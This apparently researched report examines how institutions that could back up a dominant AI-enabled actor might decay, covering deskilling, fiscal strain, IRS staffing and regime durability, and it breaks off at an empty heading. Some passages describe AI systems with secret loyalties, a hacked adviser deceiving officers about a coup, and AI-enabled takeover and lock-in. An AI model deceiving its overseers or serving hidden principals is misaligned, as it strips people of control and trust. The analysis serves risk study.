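# Institutional backups and recovery if a dominant AI-enabled actor fails

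## What is a backup institution, and which actor might fail?

Modern societies divide work among many organisations. One office collects taxes, another pays pensions, courts settle disputes, and private firms move money, food and electricity. The work overlaps a good deal, so when one organisation stops, another can often do part of its job for a while. Institutional redundancy is this overlap, in which more than one institution can perform the same function. A backup institution has the people, money, records and legal authority to take over a function.

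Advanced AI could weaken this arrangement. A system able to do most kinds of office work might let one organisation do what now takes hundreds, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme outcome in which a single country, company or person holds almost all global power. Most writing on this prospect is about how to prevent it, and much less is about what happens afterwards. If one actor took over most of a society's work, the organisations that used to do it withered, and the actor then broke down, recovery would depend on whatever was left. Recovery here means the return of a lost function to an acceptable level under an accepted authority.

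### The dominant AI-enabled actor

A dominant AI-enabled actor is a government, company or joint project whose control of advanced AI lets it perform or direct most of a society's important functions. No such actor exists yet. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Power concentration, the shift of control over important decisions to a few people or organisations, would have to go much further to produce a dominant actor.

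The actor could be a state. Rulers have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials to go along with them, but Stead and Hobbs argue in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that loyal AI systems could replace these people. The actor could also be a company, which would start without an army or the power to make law and would become dominant because everyone else depended on its models and computers. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A company can also go bankrupt, sell itself to a rival or move abroad, which states seldom do.

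The dominant actor could also be a joint project between government and companies. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario in which the US government, afraid of China, merges the country's AI development into "Project Fortress" under a council of officials and laboratory executives. The leading company, Apex AI, holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. A government would normally rescue a failing company, and a competent company can support a failing government, but here the two are one organisation running on one company's software. This exposes them to what engineers call common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables a system and its backup together.

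A milder version of the problem already exists. Hospitals, banks, councils and armies are separate institutions with their own staff and legal powers, but many now depend on the same few AI suppliers. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of American critical infrastructure, expect AI to gradually displace human labour, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in British local government, puts Microsoft's contracts since 2018 at over £1 billion, nearly three times the total for the next largest supplier, the data-analysis company Palantir.

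Two councils or banks that seem independent can fail at the same time if they rely on the same AI model. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that in British finance, a fault in a widely used model would hit every firm relying on it at once, and that no single firm can see the full shared exposure. Using different suppliers may not solve this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, and so may share weaknesses.

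### Four kinds of failure

Failure can mean four things here. The actor can stop working, as a firm does when its money runs out. It can split into two factions that each claim the accounts, passwords and right to give orders. It can be cut off from the people who depend on it while it still works normally. And it can stay in charge and keep every service running, but do the work badly or harmfully.

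A small example of a cut-off came in February 2026, when the Trump administration designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred it from federal contracts. Anthropic had refused to loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its models were the first on classified military networks. Eight months later, in late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They cited press reports that the military was struggling to remove Anthropic's model Claude from mission-critical systems. The replacement was in doubt even though Anthropic was still operating and other AI firms were signing deals with the Pentagon.

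An actor that performs badly while still in charge is the hardest to recover from. When a payment system goes down, people notice within hours, and those who can help have an obvious reason to. Bad decisions are harder to notice. A benefits system that wrongly refuses one claimant in fifty looks from outside as if it works. The evidence may also reach people through the actor itself. In the Project Fortress story, citizens ask their AI advisers about a merger that Apex wants, and the advisers, mostly built by the two merging companies, argue persuasively for it.

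If a failing actor still controls the money, the records and the police, a backup has to dislodge it before it can do the job, and people may be reluctant to try. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation can keep legal authority over an AI system, and physical access to it, and still find intervention very difficult because it lacks a workable alternative. The old staff retire while the failing actor stays in place. A sudden stop would probably do more damage in its first week than this kind of failure, but it would give recovery a clear starting date.

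The size of a failure also depends on whether only the government falls or the state itself collapses. When a government falls, even in a coup, civil servants usually keep working. In a state collapse, the institutions themselves break down. The political scientists Daniel Lambach, Eva Johais and Markus Bayer define state collapse as the inability to make and enforce binding rules, keep a monopoly on violence and collect taxes, and they found only 17 cases between 1960 and 2007. In Iraq in 2003, Libya in 2011 and Afghanistan in 2021, the rulers and much of the state beneath them fell at about the same time.

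AI could blur this distinction. Officials below the ministers stay on when a government changes, but a dominant AI-enabled actor would have automated their work. If the AI systems obey whoever lawfully holds office, a successor inherits a working state, perhaps more smoothly than successors do now. If they obey a particular person or firm, the state may stop working when that leader is removed. 80,000 Hours raises this possibility for military AI, which a government might train to be loyal to a head of state instead of the law.

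### What a backup needs

A working backup needs people, skills, money, records, legal authority and public acceptance. State pensions illustrate why each is necessary. If the dominant actor calculates and pays a country's pensions and the payments stop, the obvious candidate to take over is a regional benefits office that used to do the work.

The office needs enough people to handle new claims, deaths and appeals, and those people need the right skills. A clerk who has spent five years approving an AI system's output may never have worked out an entitlement by hand. The office also needs money for next month's pensions as well as its own wages. In the Project Fortress story, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue by 2032, so the failure that stopped the payments could also empty the account they come from. The office needs records of who qualifies, what they paid in, which bank they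 use and who has died since, in a form that can be read without the actor's software. It needs legal authority to spend public money, or the banks will rightly refuse its instructions. It also needs public acceptance, because pensioners have to treat its decisions as final and workers have to keep contributing. Both would break down if a rival office sent out different letters.

An office without money, records or authority pays nobody. An office without acceptance may manage for some months, until contributions dry up.

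A backup needs less if its aim is modest. The office could send everyone last month's amount again, which takes one file, a funded account, a legal instruction and a few staff. The file would become outdated as some pensioners died, and new pensioners would get nothing, but people could still buy food while the office relearned the rules. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI systems, argues for a duty of roughly this kind. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI-related interruption, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. Neither existing continuity law nor the current AI instruments impose that duty, and the continuity rules do not require anyone to be able to deliver the service without AI.

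### The argument in four steps

The worry about lost backups rests on a chain of claims:

1. AI lets one actor absorb many functions.
2. The institutions that used to perform them decay.
3. The actor can fail.
4. Recovery needs working alternatives, and by then few exist.

Absorption requires AI to perform whole functions, including the difficult parts, and one actor to keep its lead long enough to exploit it. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but also lists reasons it may never happen. The feedback from AI doing AI research may be weak, competition may give many actors equally capable systems, and people with power today, including voters, will try hard to keep it.

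A displaced institution decays when it loses staff, budgets, records or legal standing faster than anyone could restore them. Disuse alone is not enough. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that judgment from an IT official at the US Agriculture Department. This is a kind of decay, though the official blamed cuts, not AI. The best objection is that AI also makes rebuilding easier. If a model can do a pension office's work, a second copy could replace the office, possibly within hours. That seems right about people and skills, but a second copy would not restore money, records, authority or acceptance, and it would not help if it had the same fault as the first.

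A dominant actor can fail even if it is entrenched. The main fear in much of the literature is lock-in, in which a ruler, institution or set of values becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Stead and Hobbs include this in their definition of extreme concentration, an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Backups would be unnecessary if such an order were also competent and benign for ever, but an entrenched actor can still do its job badly, and then nobody can make it stop. Lock-in would make some kinds of failure less likely but prolong the kind that is hardest to correct. How likely a dominant actor is to fail is a separate and disputed question.

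Recovery may not require backups that exist in advance, because people improvise and neighbours help. Backups are necessary where people need something, such as food or water, sooner than they can improvise a supply, and where no outsider is both able and welcome to help. An actor dominant in one country leaves foreign governments and firms intact, but a globally dominant one might not. A safer claim is that having backups already in place makes recovery quicker and less violent.

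### What the existing work says about recovery

Few people work on any of this. 80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen working on AI-enabled power concentration, and *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post, names three organisations, one of them the author's own. They work mainly on prevention. 80,000 Hours recommends training AI to follow the law, auditing models for secret loyalties, sharing access to the best systems and protecting whistleblowers. One of its proposals, data centres in democracies outside the United States, would also create a backup, but 80,000 Hours offers no plan for what to do after a dominant actor fails. This neglect is understandable, because people who expect a regime to be unbreakable have little reason to prepare for its failure.

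*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the two tasks in an identity. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI. Let E be a permanent loss: human extinction, or the lasting loss of civilisation's capacity or of people's meaningful control over their future. Let Q be the probability of avoiding E once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Prevention lowers P(C), and backups raise Q. With invented numbers, if P(C) is 10% and Q is 50%, the first term is 5%. Raising Q to 80% reduces it to 2%, the same result as cutting P(C) to 4% while Q stays at 50%. The last term covers gradual loss of control without a distinct disaster. For that case, the paper recommends retained expertise, independent infrastructure and decision rights that people can contest, all set up well before a crisis. It gives no figures for any of this. It also warns that recovery arrangements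 may depend on the infrastructure they are meant to replace.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, discusses AI systems that operate outside anyone's control and finds that earlier work on them is almost all about prevention and alignment. His own discussion of recovery is short. He lists what to restore first (governance, digital infrastructure, financial institutions, supply chains) and judges recovery by more than speed. A recovery that restored infrastructure but concentrated power or closed off later choices would be inadequate, so handing everything to a second dominant actor would not count as adequate. He also describes "slow capture", a loss of control over years as dependence on AI grows and human competence and oversight decline. This is close to the case of the actor that stays in charge and does badly.

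His most useful point is that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown of networks or power if they know the public could live through it. If he is right, a backup has value before any failure, even if it is never used, because it makes a shutdown a real option.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) draws on political theory to propose six tests for any plan to give an AI system authority in government. A plan must pass all six. The sixth, institutional resilience, requires the proposer to show that the system's failures would stay bounded, and that the rest of government could function if the system failed or people had to deactivate it. The test draws on James Scott's account of how centralised schemes turn catastrophic when confident planners have the power to impose their design on a civil society too weak to resist. It also draws on Elinor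 Ostrom's work on government by many overlapping authorities, which are less likely to fail together.

Rost then applies the test to a single superintelligent system with a limited constitutional mandate and finds a catastrophic single point of failure. He treats this as a problem that better institutional design might solve, and suggests having several AI systems check one another. This remedy seems less developed than the test. Several systems could share a fault, and a government that had to carry on without them would need its own staffed and funded offices.

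His example from finance is more telling. After the crisis of 2007–2008, governments added new layers of supervision but gave the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the international financial system, no enforcement authority. Capital requirements also stayed below what independent analysis suggested was necessary. The distribution of power that had made the system fragile also limited its repair. Rost concludes that designers have to build in resilience before a failure, because afterwards they will have to bargain with those who benefited from its absence.

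## How could one actor's use of AI weaken the institutions that might replace it?

A government or company that hands its work to AI could weaken the institutions that might replace it without ever deciding to abolish them. Those institutions can decline because staff leave, skills fade, funding runs out or records end up elsewhere. This could happen in six ways, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. So far, that evidence comes from ordinary automation and budget cuts.

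### AI replaces staff who could do the work or refuse it

Stead and Hobbs argue that loyal AI systems could replace officials who might otherwise refuse a ruler's orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, includes a scenario showing how this could happen. A popular president announces AI systems for the whole executive branch and demands that they put presidential directives first, with minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts let the plan go ahead and AI replaces the human staff.

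When a government replaces officials with AI, the country loses people who could refuse orders and who know how to run a customs office. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control of economies and states gradually, without a sudden AI takeover. One attraction of AI officials for a state, they write, is that such systems do not challenge authority out of conviction or form independent power bases, which is roughly what backup institutions are.

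The best-documented recent loss of government staff was at the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and AI did not cause it. The Trump administration wanted a smaller federal workforce and offered employees paid time off if they resigned. According to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026), from the inspector general who oversees the IRS, 31,273 people left between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30% of the workforce, including a third of the agents who audit tax returns. By October 2026 the head of the agency was promoting an "AI-first IRS" to get more out of the remaining staff (Heckman 2026: *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). AI seems to be filling a gap that politicians created, and many offices may come to depend on it in this way.

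An office can look fully staffed after mass resignations and still be a poor backup, because the people who return or replace those who left may lack the experience that was lost. The IRS invited 1,262 of the employees who had resigned to return, and 422 did. IRS officials told congressional auditors that losing long-serving staff who knew how to process paper returns had helped make processing much slower (Government Executive, 2026). *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that by November 2026 headcount was "consistent with historical staffing" levels, but many experienced employees had gone.

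To slow this process, Forethought proposes training government AI to obey the law even when a leader objects. That would restore some of the ability to refuse illegal orders, but still nobody would know how to run the office if the AI stopped working.

### Skills fade from disuse

Staff can also stay in their jobs but lose the ability to do them. When AI does a task and people approve the result, they get less practice, and newcomers may never learn the task. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will take it over, possibly years before it does.

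The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can flag suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a Polish study of 19 doctors at four centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared only procedures done without AI, 795 in the three months before the system arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

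That is a large fall in three months, but AI may not have caused all of it. The patients seen before and after AI arrived differed somewhat, the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, and detection of advanced adenomas did not change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have missed more because they were busier.

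A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested the question more carefully. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
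|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly differently after AI was removed than before it was introduced. AI helped the novices while they had it, but they showed no lasting gain or loss in skill. These findings are uncertain, though. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a lasting fall of about five points to a rise of about two, and three of the novices did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase.

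There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, appraised nine primary studies, and only the Polish one measured doctors' unaided skill after routine AI use. The doctors in both colonoscopy studies also kept doing the procedure themselves, whereas a dominant actor would take over whole jobs for years. Over that time, institutions would probably lose more skill to retirement than to lack of practice. At the IRS, 40% of employees aged 55 or over left within a year. Regular practice without AI would slow the loss of skill, but someone has to pay for the slower work.

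### Tax revenue comes from a few AI owners

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of online essays, compares a future AI economy with rentier states, which rely on income such as oil money instead of their citizens' taxes. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink and a few AI companies pay most of the tax. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that governments would then have little reason to educate people or keep their goodwill. The schools and local offices that might supply replacement staff would lose funding, and citizens would have less leverage to defend them.

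Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model the first part of this story for Europe. They write the government's deficit, before interest payments, as

b = s_E − τ_L·s_L − τ_K·(1 − s_L) − τ_c·(1 − s_E) − τ̃

Every term is a share of value added, the total income that production generates. Spending on public services is s_E, workers' share of income is s_L, and the tax rates on labour, capital and consumption are τ_L, τ_K and τ_c. The last term, τ̃, is all other taxes minus transfers and other spending. If the workers' share falls by x and nothing else in the equation changes, the deficit grows by (τ_L − τ_K)·x. For example, if the tax rates were 40% on labour and 20% on capital, and the workers' share fell by five percentage points, the deficit would grow by one percentage point of value added.

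In the main scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but the deficit still rises by nearly one point if public services grow with demand. If the government freezes services in real terms, the deficit falls by 1.5 points, which gives a finance ministry a good reason to do so.

This is a small AI shock in which everyone still has a job and wages rise. It supports the claim that income moves to lightly taxed capital, but the claim that governments would then stop caring about citizens depends on a comparison with oil states, whose record is mixed. The Intelligence Curse cites Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which earned about the same resource income per person. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Political scientists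 quoted in the essay attribute much of the difference to rulers' fear of revolt, which automated security forces could remove.

Strong institutions also help if they are in place before the money arrives. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it now has a public fund of more than $1.7 trillion. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, proposes a tax on tokens, the chunks of text that AI systems read and write, and recommends that governments pass it before they lose the incentive to. The tax would raise money but leave the treasury dependent on the same few companies. It would help backup institutions only if the government saved some of the money or gave it to institutions outside its control.

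### Duplicate offices look like waste

Once an AI system can do the work of two offices, a government may be tempted to close the second, because it pays for that office every year but sees the benefit only when the first one fails. Clear cases of a government closing an office because AI made it look redundant are hard to find, so this concern rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

During a government shutdown in October and November 2025, the IRS sent termination notices to 1,313 employees, including 274 at IRS University, its training arm, and 122 support staff in the office that hears taxpayers' appeals. These groups are tempting to cut because they bring in little tax in the short term, but a tax agency trying to recover would need both. Court orders cancelled the notices and the employees went back to work.

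Congressional auditors called the wider 2025 cuts "not targeted or strategic", and within months the IRS was letting some people withdraw their resignations to fill critical vacancies. IRS audits collected $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the CBS News article *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Lost revenue is harder to foresee than savings on salaries. Laws that require agencies to keep a minimum capacity would slow this kind of weakening, provided that courts can still enforce them.

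### Records and advice pass through one supplier

Suppose officials choose one company's AI because it is clearly better than its rivals'. They convert their records to its formats, and soon every department gets its advice from that AI. A backup office might then keep its staff and building but have neither its own copy of the records nor an independent view of what has gone wrong.

Forethought imagines a scenario in which plotters exploit an army's reliance on one AI adviser. The army has several AI suppliers, but most officers use the same adviser because it is better than the others. A few senior officers hack it so that it tells everyone a coup already has wide support. Nobody resists, because each officer believes that everyone else has accepted the coup. A faulty adviser could do similar damage without any plot.

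Some public bodies already depend on AI suppliers in this way. Microsoft receives a large share of British councils' AI spending, and the Pentagon has had trouble replacing Claude. An office that wants to leave a supplier also needs technical staff who can get its records out. The IRS lost 29% of its IT department in a year, and a reorganisation moved more people elsewhere, for a total reduction of 42%.

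Forethought recommends buying critical AI from several independent developers, but in its own scenario the army had done so and everyone still used the same adviser. Departments would have to use different systems in practice, including some that are slightly worse, and keep up-to-date copies of their records outside all of them.

### Automated force needs no consent

Governments depend on soldiers and police to obey. Kulveit and colleagues describe two limits this puts on a government. Its forces may turn on it if it treats the people they come from too badly, and individual officers can refuse an order. Replacing soldiers and police with robots that answer to one person would remove both limits.

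If only the failing actor can command the weapons, a court or regional government may be unable to take over even if it has the legal authority, staff and money.

A coup using military AI is the most speculative route. Forethought says it would require AI far beyond what existed in early 2025, but not an entirely automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that the systems refuse illegal orders. Commanders may resist letting AI refuse orders, since existing military AI follows instructions and leaves its human operators to judge whether they are legal.

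### How the losses feed each other

*Disempowerment spirals*, an essay on how complex systems collapse, defines these spirals as feedback loops in which a threat weakens an actor's capacity to respond to it. When organised crime takes over a city, for example, each corrupt policeman makes it easier to silence the next witness. The essay divides the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and coordination (getting people to act together).

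The six routes damage reasoning, implementation and coordination. Reliance on one adviser weakens reasoning. The loss of staff, skills and money weakens implementation. Coordination weakens when force is automated and when workers' strikes no longer hurt the government.

These problems also cause one another, though each decision involved may look sensible to the person making it. For example, a budget squeeze might lead a ministry to close its second office. With no other office to compare its work with, the ministry relies more on its AI supplier, including for advice on how many staff it needs. The people who would have spotted the system's mistakes leave, so the mistakes last longer, and reversing the change becomes more expensive each year.

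Filling gaps in one part of an organization can draw staff away from others, as happened on a small scale at the IRS. After 11,330 people left the division that helps taxpayers, the agency moved 1,173 employees from other divisions to cover for them. More than half came from senior grades, which often include specialists, and many ended up answering phones, presumably delaying their usual work.

*Disempowerment spirals* also argues that the point of no return usually comes well before the collapse. Suppose an office loses 50 experienced people every year and can train one replacement for every ten it still has. It needs 500 experienced people to replace those who leave. With 600 it trains 60 a year and grows, but with 400 it trains only 40, and it can train fewer each year as it shrinks. An office just below 500 would still look healthy even though it had started to shrink.

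Remedies can make things worse too. Kulveit and colleagues consider a state that shares AI profits with people who have lost their wages. The state no longer depends on these people, who now rely on it for income.

Whether such loops would run away is open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues. The IRS case gives the doubters some support, because the agency's staff losses provoked a response. Courts cancelled layoffs, auditors published what had gone wrong, and the agency hired more than 4,000 people in 2026. But those hires only kept pace with departures, leaving headcount mostly unchanged. The response also relied on courts and auditors that the agency did not control.

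### An illustration: a tax office over ten years

The numbers in this example are invented. A country receives 4.4 million tax returns a year. An experienced clerk can process ten a day by hand, or 2,200 a year, so the country needs 2,000 clerks.

In year 1, AI reads the tax returns and clerks approve the results. By year 5, AI decides everything except appeals, the regional branches have closed, and the tax office has stopped training staff to process returns by hand. By year 10, most of the old clerks have retired and the records are stored in a supplier's system.

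| Year | Clerks who can work unaided | Time to process one year's returns by hand | What the office could do without its AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 year | Everything, with late refunds |
| 5 | 500 | 4 years | Appeals, the largest companies and urgent refunds |
| 10 | 40 | 50 years | Tell employers to keep sending last month's deductions |

Fifty years is probably too optimistic, because by then lawmakers may have written tax rules that only a computer can apply, such as rates that change every month with each family's income.

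In year 5 the office could still ask former clerks to come back. If a third of the 1,500 who left agreed, as happened at the IRS, it would have 1,000 clerks and could process a year's returns in two years. By year 10 the former clerks would have retired or not seen a tax return in years.

The emergency measure in year 10 is still worth having because it would keep nurses and police paid. It would become less accurate over time, as resending last month's pensions would.

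### How AI could make backups stronger

The discussion so far assumes that only the main office gets AI. Many of the difficulties shrink if the backup gets it too.

The biggest change AI makes is to the cost of a backup. Few governments would pay 2,000 clerks to stand by in case of a disaster, but a second AI system, with a small staff and its own copy of the records, could process the same tax returns for a fraction of the price. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years to build, while anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system. They give this as a reason why AI would displace people, but it also means that a country could afford a second tax office, or a parliament its own budget analysts.

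AI can also stretch scarce expertise. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Doctors using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less scan reading. A small backup unit could therefore cover more work. In Norway, the novices improved while they had AI, which is when a half-trained emergency team would need the help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who learned with AI did better colonoscopies later, though they studied only six doctors.

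AI capability could also spread to other institutions. Forethought wants AI developers to share their strongest systems with legislatures, auditors and other independent bodies, which would give those bodies more power to check a government than they have now. A government may also have more money for all of this. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that growth from AI enlarges the tax base even if tax rates stay the same. Bastani and colleagues agree that revenue would rise, but they expect it to rise more slowly than the economy.

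AI can make up for a backup institution's shortage of staff and skills if the backup runs a different AI system from the dominant actor's, holds current records and keeps some people who can recognise a wrong answer. Without those people, AI may hide the shortage. Sánchez reports experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and even doctors with training in AI were misled.

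The effect on public finances depends partly on who owns the AI. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreign investors own the new capital, the deficit can grow even when the government freezes services. A country whose AI companies are abroad should therefore expect more pressure to cut spare offices than a country that can tax them at home.

A cheaper backup institution survives only if whoever controls the budget wants it to exist. A low price might persuade an ordinary finance minister, but a dominant actor might see the institution as a rival and refuse it records or legal powers, however cheap it is. AI capability spreads when several developers have similarly good systems. If one developer stays far ahead for years, backup institutions will either depend on it or fall behind.

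Cheap AI is least useful for backing up military force, because a second robot army under separate command could start a civil war, whereas a second tax office makes a country safer. Splitting control of one army among several officials, as Forethought suggests, seems better, but it has to happen before any one official can prevent it.

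## Would a dominant AI-enabled actor ever fail?

Some writers doubt that a dominant AI-enabled actor would ever fail. They argue that AI could remove the things that have brought down tyrannies in the past. If they are right, building backups and planning for recovery would be mostly wasted effort.

### The case that it would last

An 80,000 Hours article discusses stable totalitarianism, in which a regime controls its people completely and lasts for thousands of years or forever. No totalitarian regime has come close to lasting that long. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Kim family has run North Korea for a little under 80. The article gives three reasons why such regimes end: outsiders defeat them, people at home resist, or the ruler dies and the successors want something different. AI might help a regime overcome all three.

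A ruler could tell an AI system to keep pursuing his goals after his death, and give it control of the army and police. This could solve succession, which looks like the hardest problem because every ruler dies. Human institutions drift because each generation reads the founder's wishes a little differently. Engineers could prevent such drift in an AI system by storing its goals with enough spare information to detect and repair corruption, as they already do with other data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a simple way to keep officials loyal, by saving a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing the AI workforce with fresh copies. According to 80,000 Hours, the fullest treatment of whether a ruler could entrench himself like this is *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman.

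A ruler would have less to fear from domestic resistance once AI had replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. AI surveillance could also identify dissenters before they organised.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how outside rivals might disappear too. In its scenario, one project builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, and uses it to speed up AI research so much that everyone else falls far behind. The project's governing board decides what the AI must obey, including when its written rules are unclear. The project might then be able to automate over 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly and disarm other countries without bloodshed. It would be a world government in practice, and would share power only if it chose to.

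Forethought calls the prospect of one AI project becoming dominant speculative. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and whether the project can manage without outsiders. A private company is the least likely to become dominant, because its government could seize it first. Other countries might restrain even a government by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips.

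Estimates of how likely this is are rough. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over the next century below 1%. It gives a dictator about a 5% chance of success even if the technology allows it and he tries, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. The economist Bryan Caplan has given a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* takes lasting effects more seriously, and expects this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty over how well the future goes. None of these figures estimates how long a dominant AI-enabled actor would last. Such an actor could run one country for 30 years without being totalitarian or permanent, which seems much more likely than a totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years.

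### What happens when dictators die

History gives some support to the case for durability, because regimes usually survive the death of their ruler. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 autocratic leaders who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They summarise the results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, which defines a regime as the group in power and its rules for governing.

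| | Leader died in office | Leader left some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |

Uzbekistan is typical. When President Islam Karimov died in 2016, the constitution required the chairman of the Senate to take over. Power went to the prime minister instead, and the system carried on.

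Frantz and Kendall-Taylor explain this by the interests of the people around the ruler. Those still there when he dies have chosen to back him and would lose their privileges if the system collapsed, so they tend to agree on a successor. Coups and revolts happen to regimes already in trouble, so the gap between the table's columns probably reflects how healthy the regimes were as much as how the leader left.

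Institutions still make a difference. When the leader died, 22% of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed, compared with 6% of those with a strong party, army or similar body to manage the succession. The data cover only 79 deaths, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers 123 non-monarchical authoritarian regimes that were in power at some point between 1992 and 2019. One year after the exit of a leader who had ruled for at least 20 years, the same regime was still in place in 45% of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31%, and a democracy had emerged in 24%. Long-serving rulers tend to weaken institutions and push aside competent officials. Their successors often seem less able to keep control, as with Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela.

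So individual rulers are more replaceable than they look, as long as there remains a group of people with the organisation and motive to replace them. A dominant AI-enabled actor might have replaced that group with automation. The closest cases in the data are personalised dictatorships, which collapsed more often, although more than three-quarters of them survived. In the lock-in argument, an AI system takes the group's place and carries out the dead ruler's wishes, and no historical record can show how well that would work.

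The data also measure whether a regime kept power, not whether it governed well. A regime can outlast its founder while its hospitals run out of medicine.

### Identical copies and hidden loyalties

The snapshot method that keeps AI officials loyal also gives them all the same faults. Human inspectors make different mistakes, and colleagues catch some of them, but copies of one model would tend to misjudge the same unusual case in the same way, and a second copy asked to check the first would probably agree with it. Engineers can estimate how much these shared faults reduce the value of any spare. Error correction doesn't help, because it preserves the original's mistakes in every copy.

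A frozen model also goes out of date. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe this problem in surveillance systems. People who know they are being monitored by software invent new slang or move to other platforms, so a model trained on last month's behaviour becomes a poor guide to this month's. The regime has to keep retraining the model, and each retraining might shift its goals a little, which the snapshot was supposed to prevent. A sufficiently advanced system might learn new facts and keep its old goals, as people often do, but the ruler would have to be confident that his engineers could tell whether its goals had changed.

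The ruler would also have to know that the original model was loyal to him. 80,000 Hours worries about secret loyalties, where an AI system behaves as intended but quietly serves someone else, such as an executive at the company that built it or a foreign government. Such a system could pass its loyalty on to later generations of models. Outsiders would find a secret loyalty hardest to detect if one company's AI was far ahead and few people had access to it, which is the position a dominant actor would be in. If the ruler copied a secretly disloyal model across his whole government, he would lock in somebody else's goals.

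*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), an article on AI and law, goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Rulers control human officials partly through fear of punishment, but AI agents lack the psychology that makes punishment work, so a regime has no good response if they disobey. The article treats unreliable loyalty as more or less inevitable, whereas Forethought's account assumes that alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) is achievable.

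Much of the disagreement about how long a dominant actor could last is about whether alignment would work. If it does, a ruler's AI systems would obey him more dependably than any dictator's subordinates have. But the systems would also replace the people who might have noticed if they only appeared to be aligned.

### Fights over who gives the orders

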